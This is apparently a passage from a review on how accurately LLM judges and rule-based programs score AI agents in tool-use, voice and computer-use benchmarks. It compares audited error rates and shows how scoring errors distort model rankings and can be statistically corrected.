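It is unclear whether the annotators reviewed every case. Vaghasiya and colleagues write in their description of the method that annotators inspected "each flagged instance", but they don't explain what caused a case to be flagged. They count all 496 tasks as audited in their description of the experiment.

The audit appears to have covered at least some benchmarks in full. It includes 95 LiveMCPBench tasks, the number in one run of that benchmark, and 200 BFCL tasks, the number of conversations in one variant of BFCL's multi-turn test. If the 496 tasks were instead selected because they looked suspicious, 18.5% would probably overstate the error rate of the whole benchmarks. If annotators opened only the flagged cases among the 496, 18.5% would be a minimum, because unflagged errors would count as agreements.

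An audit of voice agents from September 2026 shows how large this effect can be. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Part Deux*, tested 14 voice systems on 4,200 simulated phone calls about utility bills. An LLM judge read each transcript and the agent's function calls. It checked that the agent had verified the caller before using the account, made exactly the right changes, and met other requirements, such as quoting the correct amount. The researchers then audited 228 calls:

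| How they chose the calls | Calls | False failures | False passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three passes and three failures from each of 12 systems | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Suspected errors | 116 | 43 | 1 |
| Further calls | 40 | 1 | 0 |

Of the 116 suspected errors, 44 (38%) were real. This percentage measures how often the auditors' suspicions were right, not how often the judge is wrong. The sample of 72 is a better guide to ordinary calls because it covers passes and failures from each system equally, although Meyer and colleagues favoured calls with possible evidence problems when they selected it.

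The two results are compatible. Meyer and colleagues excluded 60 calls (1.4% of the total) from their results because of confirmed wrong verdicts. At that rate, a random sample of 72 calls would contain one wrong verdict on average, and about 36% of such samples would contain none. Finding no errors in 72 calls is also consistent with a true error rate of up to about 4%.

Many of the false failures came from faulty records rather than a misunderstanding of the conversation. The most common cause was an outdated interruption marker (17 calls), followed by mistakes in applying the permitted margin for numbers (13).

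In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) sampled 150 recorded failures from five web and desktop benchmarks. They chose the failures at random within groups instead of looking for suspicious ones. Of these, 10.7% were false failures, and another 4.7% came from broken tasks, such as asking for the battery level of a virtual machine that had no battery. These are reasonable estimates for failures on those benchmarks but, like the *Forethought* review, the audit could not find false passes because it sampled only failures.

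### Fixed rules compared with LLM judges

In the four-benchmark audit, fixed rules gave the wrong verdict on 51 of 312 tasks (16.3%), and LLM judges did so on 41 of 184 (22.3%). LiveMCPBench accounts for the whole difference, since MCP-Atlas had a lower error rate than BFCL. The benchmarks also use different tasks, so the audit does not show that either method is more accurate in general.

Fixed rules have a clearer advantage in repeatability. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same settings and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with a standard deviation of 5.4 points. If the 95 tasks were independent and all had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be 4.7 points. Agents usually pass some tasks almost every time and fail others almost every time, so the scores should vary less than that. But the team reran both the agent and the judge, so it is unclear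 how much of the variation came from the judge. Scoring the same outputs repeatedly would have shown this.

Meyer and colleagues made a fairer comparison by giving a rule-based program and two LLM judges the same evidence. On 744 specific checks, the judges agreed with the program 99.1% and 98.9% of the time. The researchers reviewed the 15 disagreements and found that the judge was right in seven and the program in eight. All the program's errors came from misinterpreting speech, such as confusing a number of payments with a number of months. The judges' errors included overlooking evidence and giving verdicts that contradicted the evidence they quoted.

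An LLM judge also agreed with the program more often when it was given specific checks and the relevant evidence for each (85 of 88 calls) than when the requirements were written as general statements (76 of 88).

Vaghasiya and colleagues combine both methods in their benchmark, Tool-Veritas. A program checks the final state, and an LLM judge assesses only matters such as communication quality. The judge cannot overturn a failed state check. On 420 outputs, the benchmark's verdicts matched those of human reviewers 95.5% of the time, and all 19 errors were false failures. This is promising, but the reviewers rejected only 55 outputs, so the benchmark had few opportunities to produce a false pass. The team also had an interest in showing that its own benchmark was more accurate than the four it criticised.

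### How reliably LLM judges assess tool calls

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM judges on 3,808 synthetic workplace tasks, each with an easy, medium and hard wording. Five models wrote the tool calls. The judges gave separate scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 for the choice of tools, the parameters, the order of the calls and whether the calls covered the whole request. A rule-based program scored the same aspects against a reference, and agreement was 1 minus the average difference between its scores and the judges'.

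When the judges could not see the reference, their average agreement was 90% to 91% on easy wordings and 78% to 80% on hard ones. A 20-billion-parameter model did almost as well as GPT-5.4.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the judges' instructions made full marks the default. On hard wordings, the program gave the outputs an average score of about 75%, so a judge that gave every output full marks would have had about 75% agreement with the program. The best judge's agreement was only about four points higher. When Verma and colleagues made half marks the default, agreement rose by four to six points for outputs from the two weakest models, but by at most one point for the others.

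Showing judges the reference sometimes lowered agreement, by 3.9 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.5 points for GPT-5.4. Verma and colleagues suggest that these judges penalised valid calls for differing from the reference. However, when they gave Gemini a reference from an unrelated task, its agreement on medium and hard wordings was the same as with the correct reference. That would be surprising if Gemini were closely comparing the calls with the reference.

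The program is also an imperfect standard. Human annotators agreed with 92.7% of its scores on 120 hard tasks, but with only 82.5% of its scores for parameters, mainly because it penalised extra parameters that the tools allowed. When the researchers used the human verdicts as the standard instead, QwQ-32B fell from first to fourth among the judges.

Judges can be more reliable when their task is narrower. *PluginEval* (Xu, Julius and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2 to compare calls with a human-verified reference. Three people then reviewed 300 of the model's verdicts and confirmed 94% to 97% of them. Unlike the single 98% figure for ProactiveMobile's judge, these results are broken down by type of verdict. The reviewers confirmed every verdict of a missed or unnecessary call and 95% to 99% of passes, but only 88% to 93% of parameter errors.

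The choice of judge also affects the scores. Of 100 runs from *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use tools and images, human reviewers failed 56. Claude Sonnet passed 2 of those 56, and another judge passed 10.

Even a fault that the judge records may not affect the score. In *Catching One in Five*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied a food-ordering agent whose judge wrote 114 notes about faults in the cart or order confirmation across 220 conversations. The judge filed 113 of them under "brand voice" because it had no scoring category for such faults. The agent still passed all 220 conversations because the final pass-or-fail check did not use the judge's scores.

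### How wrong verdicts change a ranking

Let t be a model's true success rate, a the share of its right outputs that the metric accepts, and b the share of its wrong outputs that the metric accepts. Then

observed success = t × a + (1 − t) × b

The following figures are invented.

| Model | True success (t) | Right outputs accepted (a) | Wrong outputs accepted (b) | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
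| A | 60% | 85% | 2% | 51.8% |
| B | 55% | 97% | 2% | 54.3% |

Model A scores 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.02 = 0.518. Model A is better, but it ranks below model B because the metric rejects 15% of its correct outputs and only 3% of model B's. With the other figures unchanged, model A ranks below model B once the metric rejects more than about 11% of model A's correct outputs.

If the metric accepted right outputs at the same rate (a) for both models, and wrong outputs at the same rate (b) for both, it would rank the models correctly as long as a was greater than b. The observed gap would be the true gap multiplied by (a − b), so the models would look more alike than they are. With a at 85% and b at 2%, a true gap of 5 points would appear as about 4.2 points.

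A benchmark's error rate can differ between models. Tool-Veritas rejected none of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 66 correct outputs, but 6 of GPT-4o-mini's 64. The human reviewers scored MiniMax-M3 and Sonnet equally, at 66 of 70 tasks, while the benchmark placed MiniMax-M3 four tasks behind Sonnet.

In the voice-agent test, each system received between 1 and 11 confirmed wrong verdicts in 300 calls. The top nine systems kept their order after Meyer and colleagues excluded all calls affected by benchmark faults. Vapi rose from 14th to 11th, mainly because the simulated caller had often hung up on it too early.

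If the error rates are known, the formula can be rearranged to recover the true success rate:

t = (observed success − b) / (a − b)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend using outputs labelled by both people and the judge to estimate how often the judge accepts right outputs and how often it accepts wrong ones. The sample must include enough right and wrong outputs to measure both kinds of error. In one of their examples, a judge accepts 90% of right outputs and 30% of wrong ones, and its observed score is 30%. Narrowing the confidence interval for the true score to less than 10 points takes about 200 labelled outputs.

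Correcting different models' scores with the same judge error rates can make a comparison worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but two LLM judges placed it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with shared error rates widened these gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points. With separate error rates, the results were too uncertain to show which model was better. A different correction, which relies more on human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.
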